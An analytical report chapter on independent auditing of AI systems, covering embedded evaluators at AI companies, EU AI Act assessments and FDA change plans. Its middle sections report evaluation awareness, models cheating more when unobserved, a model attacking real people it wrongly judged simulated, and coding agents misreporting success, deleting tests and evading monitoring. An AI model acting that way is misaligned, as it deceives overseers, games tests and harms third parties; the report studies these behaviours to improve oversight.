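Developers of general-purpose models have traditionally let outside testers query the finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. Apollo, which studies whether models deceive their developers, points out that a company may use a model internally long before releasing it, and that many risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. It says that testing the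 final version could not have caught a recent security incident involving the software platform Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to work as an embedded evaluator itself, but its argument about timing is sound.

Preparing records for an outside evaluator can help a company find incidents it has missed. After some of its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but the search missed a set of transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff noticed the gap in August while assembling material to share with METR, a non-profit evaluator, and then found a fourth incident. Anthropic went on to scan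 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. If no outsider had been due to look at the files, staff might have noticed the gap later or not at all.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

METR tried a broader form of access in early 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company shared non-public information and gave METR access to the company's most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning. The companies had to approve what METR disclosed, but the report includes a statement that, except where noted, no company removed anything important to METR's conclusions. Such a statement would be useful in any audit that involves confidential information, because readers can at least tell whether the omissions matter.

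Later in the year, outside evaluators began working inside two of the companies. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff had access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. Its other evaluators get less access and narrower rights to publish. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Goodfire and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Goodfire studies what happens inside models, and Transluce is a non-profit research laboratory.

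The terms for Apollo and Transluce differ in ways that affect what the public will learn. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) and statements quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describe the terms for Apollo. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (Transluce) describes those for Transluce.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
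|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Six people | Six people for four months | A team for six weeks |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts and safety documents |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information |
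| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Findings from talks with employees need OpenAI's formal confirmation or separate evidence | No results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Transluce says that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, welcomes the pilots but argues that they fall short of a pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give outside evaluators employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also describes the pilot as much more restrictive than what Altman promised.

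Transluce's terms show that an auditor can have some of the four kinds of independence without the others. It accepts no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and office space. It can use some of its own tests, but OpenAI decides which internal tests and models it may examine, and must approve the staff Transluce sends. Transluce controls the wording of its report, apart from the redactions. The most serious restriction is the ban on publishing results about internal models, which outsiders have no other way to check. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which has authority over the company, will get the full version, including the material withheld from the public.

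Transluce will also publish what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Apollo can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something an employee said. These provisions impose little burden and would work just as well in a bias audit. A New York employer that had to publish a list of the records it withheld from its auditor would find it harder to buy a superficial audit.

Goodfire's assessment is the least like an audit. Its main readers will be OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks it looks more like contract work. It may well make the models safer, but a certifier would have little reason to count it as independent evidence.

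All these arrangements are voluntary, and they concern general-purpose models, not high-risk applications such as CV screening. A small software company could hardly host six evaluators for four months. A new Illinois law is the first in any US state to require annual independent audits of the largest AI developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The law is also aimed at developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, so it would not require an audit of an employer's hiring tool, even if the tool runs on one of those models.

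### Noticing a test

Even a fully independent auditor has a problem if the system can detect that it is being audited. Language models that write out their reasoning now often write that a task looks artificial. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AISI, 2026) reports that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model acts as its developers intend.

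Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that, within a few months, Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to recognising them at nearly the level of American models.

The 96% is hard to interpret on its own, because a model that had the same suspicion during 96% of its ordinary work could not tell tests from real use at all. The figure also counts only suspicions that appeared in the model's reasoning, and UK AISI finds that models are getting better at solving hard problems without visible reasoning and at controlling what their reasoning shows. A future model that never mentions tests might still suspect them without writing it down. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind UK AISI's article, that some properties that make models easy to oversee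 are weakening faster than they had expected.

### Behaving differently in a test

Noticing a test distorts the result only if it changes what the system does. Let *a* be the share of tests that a system recognises, *p* its failure rate in use and *q* its failure rate in the tests it recognises. If it treats unrecognised tests like real work, the tester will measure a failure rate of:

(1 − *a*) · *p* + *a* · *q*

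A system that recognises 96% of tests, but fails 3% of the time whether or not it recognises them, gets an accurate score of 3%. A system that recognises only half of the tests, and fails 1% of the time on those and 3% on the rest, gets a score of 2%, which is too low. The assessor therefore needs to know the difference between the two failure rates, *p* and *q*, more than the share of tests the system recognises, *a*.

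Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six OpenAI models behaved in safety tests and in real use. In the tests, agents met a warning, a restriction or an obstacle during a long task, and the study compared their decisions with similar ones from real use. All six models did worse in the tests, the opposite of what one would expect if they were trying to look good when tested. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was meant to measure substantially raised or lowered its success rate, depending on whether the description was true or false.

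Researchers at Google DeepMind, quoted in Gravity7's *The Evaluative Other*, found that Gemini models did not reliably behave better when they recognised that a scenario was artificial. When a model took the scenario for a puzzle or a challenge to its abilities, it behaved less ethically. The same essay cites a 2025 finding by OpenAI and Apollo that models' reasoning about being tested made them less likely to act covertly. Recognising a test can therefore make a model behave better or worse, so an assessor can't correct for the effect by subtracting a standard amount.

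It also varies between versions of the same product. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran Anthropic's models in an environment that tempts them to cheat, with and without a sentence saying that it belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the sentence and 7% with it. The previous version, 5.1, cheated in 57% without it and 53% with it. The experiment took a couple of days and covers one environment, and peralice calls the result tentative. The sentence also contained a hint about what the benchmark measured, so the result may fit Hsu and Arnesen's finding better than it first seems to.

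Anthropic's own measurements come closer to linking recognition of a test with behaviour. Its reviewers examined a model's internal activity during automated audits and scored whether awareness of a test had shaped one of its choices. The score was high in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for the earlier Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives little indication of whether this awareness made the choices better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, readers can't tell whether to adjust the model's safety results up or down.

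A system that suspects it is being tested can also do harm outside the test. In July 2026 an earlier model, Mythos 5, attacked real people who had no part in the security test it was taking. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations at UK AISI. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model thought the situation was simulated. Otherwise a provider could dismiss almost any failed test by pointing to the model's suspicions.

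Good behaviour is harder to interpret. Newer models did better than Mythos 5 in these investigations, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether they improved because of better training or because they recognised that they were being evaluated. Both expert teams had far more access than an ordinary auditor, yet they could not settle the question from the test results.

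It is uncertain how far these findings apply to a CV screener. The experiments used agents in long and often dramatic scenarios, which offer many clues that they are tests. A screener that receives one CV at a time, always with the same prompt, has far fewer clues, although 500 invented CVs in the same style might still look odd. An older screener without a language model would treat a test CV like any other unless its provider had programmed it to cheat.

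### Secret tests, real traffic and unannounced checks

Keeping test questions secret and replacing them regularly stops a provider from training its system on the answers. This is less effective at stopping a system from recognising that it is being tested, because a model can identify a scenario as artificial without having seen it before. New questions may also be harder or easier than the old ones, so a lower score does not necessarily mean that the system got worse. A tester can address this by keeping some old questions in each new set for comparison, but this exposes those questions for longer.

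Cases from real use contain no clues that a system is being tested, provided that the system can't tell which ones the auditor picks. This is the idea behind the sealed audits that deVadoss proposes. It is also a strength of New York's law, which normally requires auditors to use historical data, because a hiring tool can't adjust its behaviour for an audit of decisions it has already made.

Zhang and colleagues at Transluce examined 8,600 real sessions in which people used AI agents to write software (*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, 2026). In about 2% of sessions an agent seriously misrepresented its success, and in about 2% it seriously evaded monitoring. Some agents claimed approval they had never received, or deleted a test and reported that they had converted it. This behaviour arose in ordinary use, without scenarios designed to provoke it. The rates may not hold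 for other users, because the sessions came from a public collection and from Transluce's own work.

An auditor who relies on real traffic finds a fault only after it has affected somebody, and the sample may not include rare but serious cases. The auditor can address some of these problems by using both real and invented cases and comparing the failure rates on similar decisions, as OpenAI is starting to do routinely. A large gap between the rates would be a reason not to rely on the invented cases.

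Unannounced checks mainly guard against cheating by the provider. An auditor could open an account as an ordinary customer, submit the same CVs that the provider had tested, and compare the decisions. If the provider had prepared a special version for certification, the two sets of decisions would differ by more than the normal variation between runs. EU product law already lets market surveillance authorities inspect without notice and obtain samples under a cover identity, and Article 74 of the AI Act lets them use these powers remotely. A private auditor would need a contractual right to do the same. An unannounced check does not help if the model recognises the test CVs, so the auditor should submit real or realistic ones.

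An easier check is to measure the effect of recognition directly, by running the same cases with and without a hint that they are a test. If the failure rate stays the same, the assessor has some reason to trust the other results. The assessor has to repeat the comparison after every model update, because Fable 5.1 and 5.2 reacted so differently.

### The objection that outsiders lack context

Companies often object that outside auditors misunderstand their systems. An auditor might mistake a hiring screener's preference for candidates with a forklift licence for bias, without knowing that the warehouse job requires one. An auditor may also spend weeks rediscovering a fault that the engineers could have explained in five minutes. These are good reasons to give auditors more information, and companies decide how much they get.

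METR's work with Anthropic suggests that an auditor can have inside information and still be independent. METR (2026) used non-public material to review the part of an Anthropic risk report that dealt with AI automating AI research. It published its original review and then an updated one that reflected changes Anthropic planned to make to the report, so readers can see what METR thought before and after the discussion with Anthropic.

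A company's own testers have blind spots too. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, and Anthropic, quoted by VentureBeat, said that no single research team could "explore the full space of productive evaluation ideas alone". Rivals know where to look for faults, but they have an interest in finding them in each other's products, and perhaps also in avoiding a dispute. OpenAI has also let outside laboratories apply their own methods to its models, both before and since that exercise, according to its account of its external testing.

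For a CV screener, the provider and the employer could tell the auditor what the job really requires and which faults they already know about. The three could then write most of the tests together, while the auditor writes perhaps a fifth alone and keeps those secret. If the screener did much worse on the secret tests, the auditor would have to find out whether those tests misrepresented the job or the shared ones were too easy, and would need to be free to publish the answer.

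## Trial assessments, their cost and the supply of assessors

Tests, records and independent auditors amount to an assessment only when somebody uses them to decide whether an actual system passes. Few people have published an attempt to assess a system against the AI Act's high-risk requirements, and one of the most detailed attempts concerns an art installation.

### An installation that reads faces

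*Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2026) describes an assessment of the software behind RIOT, an interactive film by the artist Karen Palmer. The viewer stands in front of a webcam, and the software guesses the viewer's emotion and changes the story to match. The paper treats the software as high-risk because the Act lists emotion recognition among its biometric uses. The assessment used a catalogue from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, a detailed questionnaire covering fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. For each criterion, the assessor gathers evidence and uses it to argue that the system is good enough.

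An earlier attempt had stalled because nobody maintained EmoPy, the installation's original emotion-recognition software. The researchers could list its faults but not repair them. This time they rebuilt the model, matched its behaviour to the published results for the original, and went through a full cycle:

1. They assessed the rebuilt model, starting from the faults they already knew about.
2. They rated the risks and chose to examine reliability and fairness. Other dimensions also carried a medium risk, but the team ran out of time for them.
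3. They changed the data, the model and the training method.
4. They answered the catalogue's questions on reliability and fairness again for the new model.

The first model sorted photographs into anger, fear, calm and surprise, and was right 54% of the time. It failed the assessment partly because the photographs came without information on sex, race or age, so nobody could check whether it was fair. Tests also showed that it gave its chosen emotion a probability of only about 27%, when an equal split among the four emotions would give each 25%. The original documentation reported the model's accuracy but did not reveal these low probabilities. Autischer and colleagues conclude that assessors who only read documents can miss serious problems.

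To improve the model, they enlarged it, added a third collection of photographs and trained it on altered copies that imitated poor lighting, blur and head coverings. They also used FairFace, software that estimates sex, race and age from a face, to label the people in the photographs.

| | First model | Improved model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | about 1,700 | over 300,000 |
| Original photographs | 20,940 | 23,630 |
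| Accuracy | 53.9% | 68.2% |
| Confidence in the chosen emotion | 27% | 78.7% |
| Entropy (0 is certain, 1.39 is undecided) | 1.38 | 0.53 |
| Accuracy for women and men | unknown | 69.8% and 66.2% |
| Accuracy for people over 70 | unknown | 45.6% |

The improved model was right for nearly 70% of white people, 67% of Asian people and 62% of African-American people. Autischer and colleagues judged these gaps acceptable and concluded that the model met the catalogue's requirements for reliability and fairness.

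The rise in accuracy is less certain than it looks in the table, because the two models were tested on different photographs. The second test included the new collection, and the team had halved the number of calm faces in the data. Running both models on the same photographs would show how much of the 14-point gain came from the model. The fairness figures depend on labels guessed by another program. If its mistakes are random, they mix the groups together and make the gaps between them look smaller than they are.

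The verdict also depends on limits that no law or standard set. The minimum accuracy was 60%, which the model missed for people over 70 and for blurred images (54.9%). Autischer and colleagues accepted the shortfall for older people, who are not the installation's main audience, because they could not find more photographs of them. They accepted the shortfall for blurred images because an operator can prevent blur. These decisions are reasonable for an art installation, but Autischer and colleagues say that other uses would require fixing the age gap before certification.

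### Why a pass was not legal conformity

Autischer and colleagues state that their result does not establish compliance with the AI Act. Fraunhofer completed the catalogue before the Act was final. The catalogue is not a harmonised standard, and answering its questions does not replace the Act's own assessment procedure. A provider would first have to check that the use is legal, because the Act has banned emotion recognition in workplaces and schools since February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons.

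The term "self-certification" is imprecise, since a maker's own statement is only a declaration, not a certification. EN 18286, the only harmonised standard available so far, would not establish whether 68% accuracy is enough, so a company selling the same model for a permitted use would still need a notified body.

The exercise was more useful for developing the system. The catalogue's questions led the team to look for demographic data and to measure confidence, and much of the documentation came from work they were doing anyway. However, no comparison team worked without the catalogue, and a competent engineer might have noticed the 27% without it.

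### From Article 15 to a test of confidence

A provider that starts from the law instead of a questionnaire needs to know which checks each article requires. Buscemi and colleagues sorted the Act's obligations into 11 broad requirements, divided those into 48 narrower ones, and assigned 66 verification activities to them. They classify each activity as either a control, which is an organisational measure such as naming the person who can approve a release, or a test, which measures how the system behaves. They also label each activity by whether it examines the data, model, processes or final product.

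Of the 66 activities, 53 are controls and 13 are tests. Five of the tests concern robustness and accuracy. Human oversight has seven controls and no tests, although a provider could test it, for instance by planting wrong scores among real ones and counting how many the recruiters catch. The proportions depend on how the activities are divided, but they suggest that even perfect automated testing would cover a minority of what an assessor has to check.

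For example, the mapping links Article 15, on accuracy and robustness, to the requirement "technical robustness and safety", then to "accuracy and uncertainty", and finally to a test of the model's calibration. This test checks whether the model's stated confidence matches its performance. A well-calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident.

The mapping stops there, without a formula or a pass mark. A common way to complete it is to sort the predictions into groups by confidence and calculate the average mismatch:

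*E* = Σ (*n*_*b*/*n*) · |*a*_*b* − *c*_*b*|

Here *n* is the number of predictions, *n*_*b* is the number in group *b*, *a*_*b* is the share of those that are correct, and *c*_*b* is their average confidence. *E* is at least the difference between overall accuracy and overall confidence.

If the emotion recogniser's published averages cover the same photographs, the improved model's *E* is at least 78.7 − 68.2 = 10.5 percentage points. Autischer and colleagues count the rise in confidence as a gain in reliability, but the model went from being very underconfident to being overconfident. An overconfident system that passes uncertain cases to a person will pass on too few.

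The first model's low confidence may also have been less significant than it seemed. Its training method rewarded the relative sizes of its four outputs and ignored their overall scale, which affects the probabilities calculated from them. Rescaling the outputs might have raised the model's confidence without changing any of its answers. Assessors need to understand such details to judge whether an improvement is real or cosmetic.

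Buscemi and colleagues illustrate the mapping with software that the Swedish truck maker Scania is developing to detect cyberattacks on the networks inside vehicles. Under calibration, they mention confidence intervals and adjustable thresholds. But a confidence interval shows how precise an accuracy measurement is, and a system whose accuracy has been measured very precisely can still be badly overconfident. They list calibration curves, which would show whether the system is overconfident, under technical documentation instead.

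The Scania case contains no measured results, so it shows how to organise an assessment but not whether the software would pass. Some entries describe completed work, such as a stress test with heavy simulated traffic, while others are instructions, such as providing a simpler fallback. If the software counts as high-risk because it is part of a vehicle, Scania also could not yet use the case for formal approval. Jacobs and colleagues point out that no conformity assessment procedure for the AI Act's requirements currently applies to such systems.

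### 488 questions about recruitment software

*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed list of questions for a CV screener. Academic researchers worked with developers and compliance staff at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo to turn Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV into 94 checklist items and 488 questions. They wrote the checklist for a system that uses another company's language model to read CVs, score applicants and draw up a shortlist, with recruiters making the final decision. A provider would have to show that it satisfies all 94 items.

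Punzi and colleagues suggest evidence for some of the questions but do not sort them by whether software could answer them. The table sorts shortened versions of seven questions this way.

| Question | What software can measure | What a person has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Do the test data represent real use? | Differences in language and format between test CVs and recent applications | Which differences matter |
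| Which features do you assume predict job performance? | How far a score moves when a feature is removed from the CV | Whether the feature is relevant to the job |
| Which output patterns suggest a risk? | When the gap between groups exceeds a limit | What the limit should be |
| Could faults in another company's system cause errors? | Whether scores change after a model update | Which faults to prepare for |
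| What helps recruiters interpret a score? | Which parts of a CV affected the score | Whether recruiters understand the explanation |
| Do the instructions describe the limits of the data? | Whether the section exists | Whether it is accurate and clear |
| Why did you choose a public or private test dataset? | Nothing | Whether the reason is good |

Most of these questions need both automated testing and an assessor's judgement. Software could show that removing a career break from a CV raises the score by eight points, and could repeat that measurement every night. It could not determine whether eight points is unfair, or whether a break matters for a job that requires a current licence. Four of the ten questions on the design of test data are about why or how the provider chose something, and no test of the system would answer them.

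Continuous assessment could make use of this division. The provider could list, for each question, the events that make its answer out of date. After a model update, software would repeat the measurements and send the affected questions back to a person. The reasons for choosing a dataset would remain valid until somebody changed the dataset.

Other questions are hard to answer because the provider relies on other companies' components. One is whether the provider can see the whole process that produces a score, which it usually can't if it uses a closed model. Punzi and colleagues explain that a model's developer must give the authorities a detailed account of how the model was trained, but must give companies that build on it only a shorter, more general one. The provider, which has the legal duty to prove conformity, therefore knows less than the regulator could find out. A contract can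 narrow this gap, though a small software firm has little bargaining power against a large model developer.

Nobody has yet published results from using the questions on a working recruitment system. Punzi and colleagues recommend user studies next, and want to involve affected people and civil society organisations. Job applicants might well ask things that a bank's developers and compliance staff did not think of.

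### Spain's sandbox and the CertifAI trials

A regulatory sandbox lets companies develop and test AI systems under the supervision of a public authority. Spain ran an early pilot, and participants, advisers and likely future regulators wrote a set of guides based on it. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), published one on conformity assessment that uses a smart insulin pump and a biometric attendance system as its main examples.

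The guide is meant to explain the procedure, not to report how the participants' systems performed. It is not binding, and AESIA describes its recommendations as provisional until harmonised standards are available. The December 2025 version reproduces the rule on AI inside other products as it stood before the July 2026 amendments, so the pump's manufacturer would have to check it against the new law. AESIA had planned to update the guide once legislators approved the changes.

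Sandboxes could produce much better evidence than guides, because the authorities see systems that fail as well as those that succeed. Buscemi and colleagues propose using a common mapping to structure the final reports of sandbox projects. If authorities published those reports with trade secrets removed, readers could compare how different systems did on the same requirement. Opportunities for such trials are growing. According to the European Parliament and Council's preamble to the July amendments, the Commission's AI Office may now run an EU-level sandbox, and companies may test AI for medical devices and other Annex I products in real conditions outside a sandbox.

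CertifAI, an EU research project, worked on continuously certifying the cybersecurity of digital products. DNV, a certification company that took part, says on its page *CertifAI* that the project ran from September 2023 to August 2026 with about €3.9 million of EU funding. The project developed tools to list a product's software components, find and assess vulnerabilities in them, and build a structured argument linking security claims to evidence. It planned five trials in areas such as maritime drones, railways, wildfire sensors and smart grids.

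DNV's explanation of why companies need such tools fits the experience with the emotion recogniser. According to DNV, many vendors treat compliance as a final step before launch, so an unexpected finding sends them back to development and they have to produce new evidence. Continuous checks during development should reveal such problems while they are still cheap to fix.

It is harder to tell whether CertifAI achieved this. In May 2026, three months before the project ended, the EU's public record of it, CORDIS's *Agile conformance assessment for cybersecurity CERTIFication enhanced by Artificial Intelligence*, listed initial versions of the threat model, the prediction method and the overall framework. TECNALIA, the research centre that led the project, promises significantly lower internal compliance costs in *An AI-driven solution that ensures cybersecurity*. DNV calls lower cost a goal.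 Supporting the claim requires figures from the trials, such as the hours a company spent recertifying a product with and without the tools.

DNV also raises a concern that the project did not resolve. If providers use AI to produce evidence and certifiers use AI to assess it, one AI tool will be checking another's output. Both tools might use the same underlying model, in which case the certifier's could overlook the same faults as the provider's.

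### What a published pass is worth

All these cases come from people with a stake in the result. Autischer and colleagues did not write the Fraunhofer catalogue, but they built the model, chose which dimensions to examine and judged whether it passed. They acknowledge that an independent assessment would add validation. Buscemi and colleagues demonstrated their own mapping, and CertifAI's partners describe their own tools.

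The companies involved also chose to take part, and a company whose product fails has little reason to publish. If 20 providers tried a method and only the three that passed wrote about it, every published case would be a success, although the pass rate was 15%. Case reports can show that a procedure is workable and where it gets difficult, but not how many high-risk systems would pass or how many bad ones an assessor would approve.

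An experiment could answer the last question. The organisers would plant known faults in a system and give it to several assessors, who would work without knowing one another's findings. Their reports would show how many faults each assessor found and how often they reached the same verdict. Laboratories already compare their measurements on identical samples in a similar way. Certifiers might resist having their error rates published, but a regulator could report the results without names at first.

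### Where the hours go

The European Parliament and Council call the burden of complying with the AI Act "heavier than expected" and warn that keeping the original deadline would have risked a significant increase in costs. Neither statement gives a cost per system.

Answering the 488 recruitment questions would take one person 61 eight-hour days if each question took an hour on average. Showing that a very good screener fails in less than 0.5% of cases takes at least 598 test cases, or about 50 hours of an expert's time at five minutes per case. A screener whose failure rate is only somewhat below 0.5% might need 3,700 cases, or about 308 hours. The hour and the five minutes are assumptions, and a real provider could be much faster or slower.

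Automation lowers these costs most when a simple rule defines the failure, as with swapping two CVs. Running 3,700 CVs through a screener costs little, and software can then check the results against the rule cheaply. Automation saves much less when an expert has to judge each result. If a provider retrained its screener every quarter and had experts judge 598 new cases each time, the judging alone would take about 200 hours a year. Most of the 488 answers, by contrast, would need only an update.

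Fixed costs weigh most on small companies, because a provider with a thousand customers can spread 61 days of work across all of them and a provider with one customer cannot. The July amendments extend a simplified form of quality management from the very smallest companies to all small and medium-sized ones. This should reduce paperwork, but a small company's screener needs as many test cases as a large company's to prove the same failure rate.

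### Accredited is not yet designated

In March 2026, DEKRA (2026), a German testing company, announced that it was the first body accredited to assess biometric AI under the Act. A national authority must also designate it before it can act as a notified body, and the European Parliament and Council stress that only designated bodies may carry out the Act's third-party assessments.

This sequence helps explain why designation was late. A member state has to set up the responsible authority before that authority can designate anyone, and many were slow to do so. The missing standards made matters worse. Autischer and colleagues note that without standards, certification bodies lack objective criteria for judging a system. A company could hire assessors in the meantime, but it could not train them in a test method that the standards committees had not finished.

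Each notified body is designated to assess only certain kinds of AI, so a simple count of bodies would be a poor measure of capacity. Ten bodies designated only for lifts, for example, could not assess face-recognition software. The July amendments introduced three families of codes to define what a designation covers. One links an AI system to a product law, such as the one on medical devices. Another covers biometric systems, and the third describes the underlying technology. A body that assesses the insulin pump needs both the right product code and the right technology code.

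The codes also give an idea of the skills an assessment requires. The assessor of an insulin pump has to understand diabetes treatment, medical-device law and machine learning. Few people know all three, so certifiers will probably have to work in teams. For the emotion recogniser, the machine-learning specialist has to notice that the two models were tested on different photographs, and that a model with 78.7% confidence and 68.2% accuracy is overconfident.

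Jacobs and colleagues report a long-standing criticism that the Act entrusts assessments to private bodies under contract to the providers they assess. A shortage of assessors could ease part of this problem, because a body with plenty of work depends less on any one client. But a shortage would also lengthen waiting times, and a provider facing a deadline may choose whichever body is quickest.

CV-screening software does not have to be assessed by a notified body, and the Commission can require this only after considering whether notified bodies have enough capacity. Certifiers have little reason to hire recruitment specialists while the law does not require these assessments. Unless employers start asking for voluntary certificates, the lack of assessors could become the Commission's reason for continuing to let providers check their own software.

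## Records of regulated AI products in medicine, aviation and driving

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027, so there is no record yet of how products assessed under them behave in use. In medicine, by contrast, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised more than 1,500 devices that use machine learning by June 2026, the first in 1995, according to *AEGIS*, a proposed system for supervising medical AI after release. Aircraft and car regulators have less experience with learned systems, but they have approved other safety-critical products for decades and are now adapting their methods to AI.

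### Planning changes in advance

A US manufacturer normally needs a new authorisation before it makes a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, and retraining a model can easily be such a change. Since the end of 2022, US law has offered an alternative. The manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its application, and if the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without applying again. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides the plan into three parts:

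- The description of modifications lists each planned change and the performance it should achieve.
- The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it, with acceptance limits fixed beforehand.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests will control the risks.

The current version, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), keeps these three parts. Baumhardt (2025) explains in *Small Change* that the changes have to be few and specific, so a general promise to improve the model would not be enough. The AI Act similarly exempts changes planned at the first assessment, although *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act does not specify how detailed the plan must be.

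One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that looks for misplaced feeding tubes in chest X-rays and moves suspicious images up the radiologist's queue. The plan for this software allows the manufacturer to retrain it to raise sensitivity, which is the share of misplaced tubes it catches, and to extend its use to more types of X-ray machine. The FDA leaves the figures blank, but suppose the target is a rise from 85% to 90%. The manufacturer collects new images as the protocol prescribes, retrains the model and tests it on images kept out of training. If sensitivity reaches 90% with the required confidence, and results on the new and old machines are statistically equivalent, the manufacturer updates the labelling, informs users and releases the new version without prior FDA review.

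If sensitivity reaches only 88%, the plan does not cover the new version. If the manufacturer also trains the model to recognise collapsed lungs, it has to apply again because the plan did not include that use, even if the model learns from the same X-rays and is just as accurate. In another of the FDA's examples, a maker of ventilator software retrains its model as planned but needs a new application only because it judges the results against a different reference standard from the one in the protocol. A manufacturer that departs from its plan without a new application risks seizure of the device or a court injunction.

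### How one lung-scan classifier changed

Fibresolve is software that analyses CT scans for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs that doctors find hard to tell apart from more than 200 related diseases. The FDA authorised it in 2024, together with a change plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes the first update under that plan. Version 1 used only the scan, while version 2 adds a second model that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. When those details are missing, the software falls back on version 1.

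Both versions assessed the same 300 patients from two US centres, 83 of whom had the disease. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom the software correctly clears.

| | Required | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Above 30% | 41.0% | 44.6% |
| Specificity | Above 80% | 86.6% | 88.0% |
| Change in sensitivity (95% interval) | Loss of less than 10 points | | +3.6 points (−1.2 to +9.1) |
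| Change in specificity (95% interval) | Loss of less than 10 points | | +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7) |

Version 2 met every requirement, but the evidence of improvement comes from very few patients. The two versions disagreed about ten of the 300, and the published percentages imply that version 2 was right about eight of those. The ten-point margin is also generous, because a tool that finds 41% of cases could miss almost a quarter of the cases it now finds and still be within the margin. One strength of the comparison is that it uses the version that the FDA originally authorised.

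Both versions found only 11.8% of cases among patients whose lung capacity was still above 75% of the expected level, a weakness that is not visible in the overall figures. These tend to be the milder or earlier cases.

The scans came from registries and trials that collected patients between 2005 and 2018. Testing both versions on the same patients makes the comparison fair, but doesn't show how well either version works with today's scanners and patients. The test will also become less informative if the developers reuse it for every update. Some of the paper's authors work for IMVARIA, the company that makes Fibresolve.

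### Few manufacturers use change plans

Dabek and colleagues found change plans for only 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI devices the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, as Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. Other counts are higher. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found plans for 28 (16.7%) of 168 devices in 2024 alone. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* found plans for 22 more devices, all in radiology, in 2025.

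These numbers can't all be right, since 28 and 22 add up to more than 43. Poor records may partly explain the discrepancy. The radiology review had to resolve conflicts between the FDA's database and its published summaries by hand for nine of 34 devices. In every count, however, most devices have no plan.

Manufacturers still update devices that have no change plan. *From model failure to system harm* cites a 2026 analysis in which 44.9% of radiology AI devices had received software updates. Many updates are too small to need a new authorisation, and manufacturers can apply for one when an update is larger. A change plan helps only with changes that the manufacturer can foresee, a limitation that *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* raises in discussing a proposal to add such plans to EU device law.

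The most important gap for continuous assessment is in monitoring. In its guidance, the FDA asks manufacturers how often they will check performance after a change, how they will detect a decline in one group of patients, and whether they can return to an earlier version. The radiology review found neither continuous monitoring nor preset drift limits for retraining in the public summaries. The confidential applications may contain them, but hospitals that buy the devices cannot see those applications.

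### Recalls and missing clinical studies

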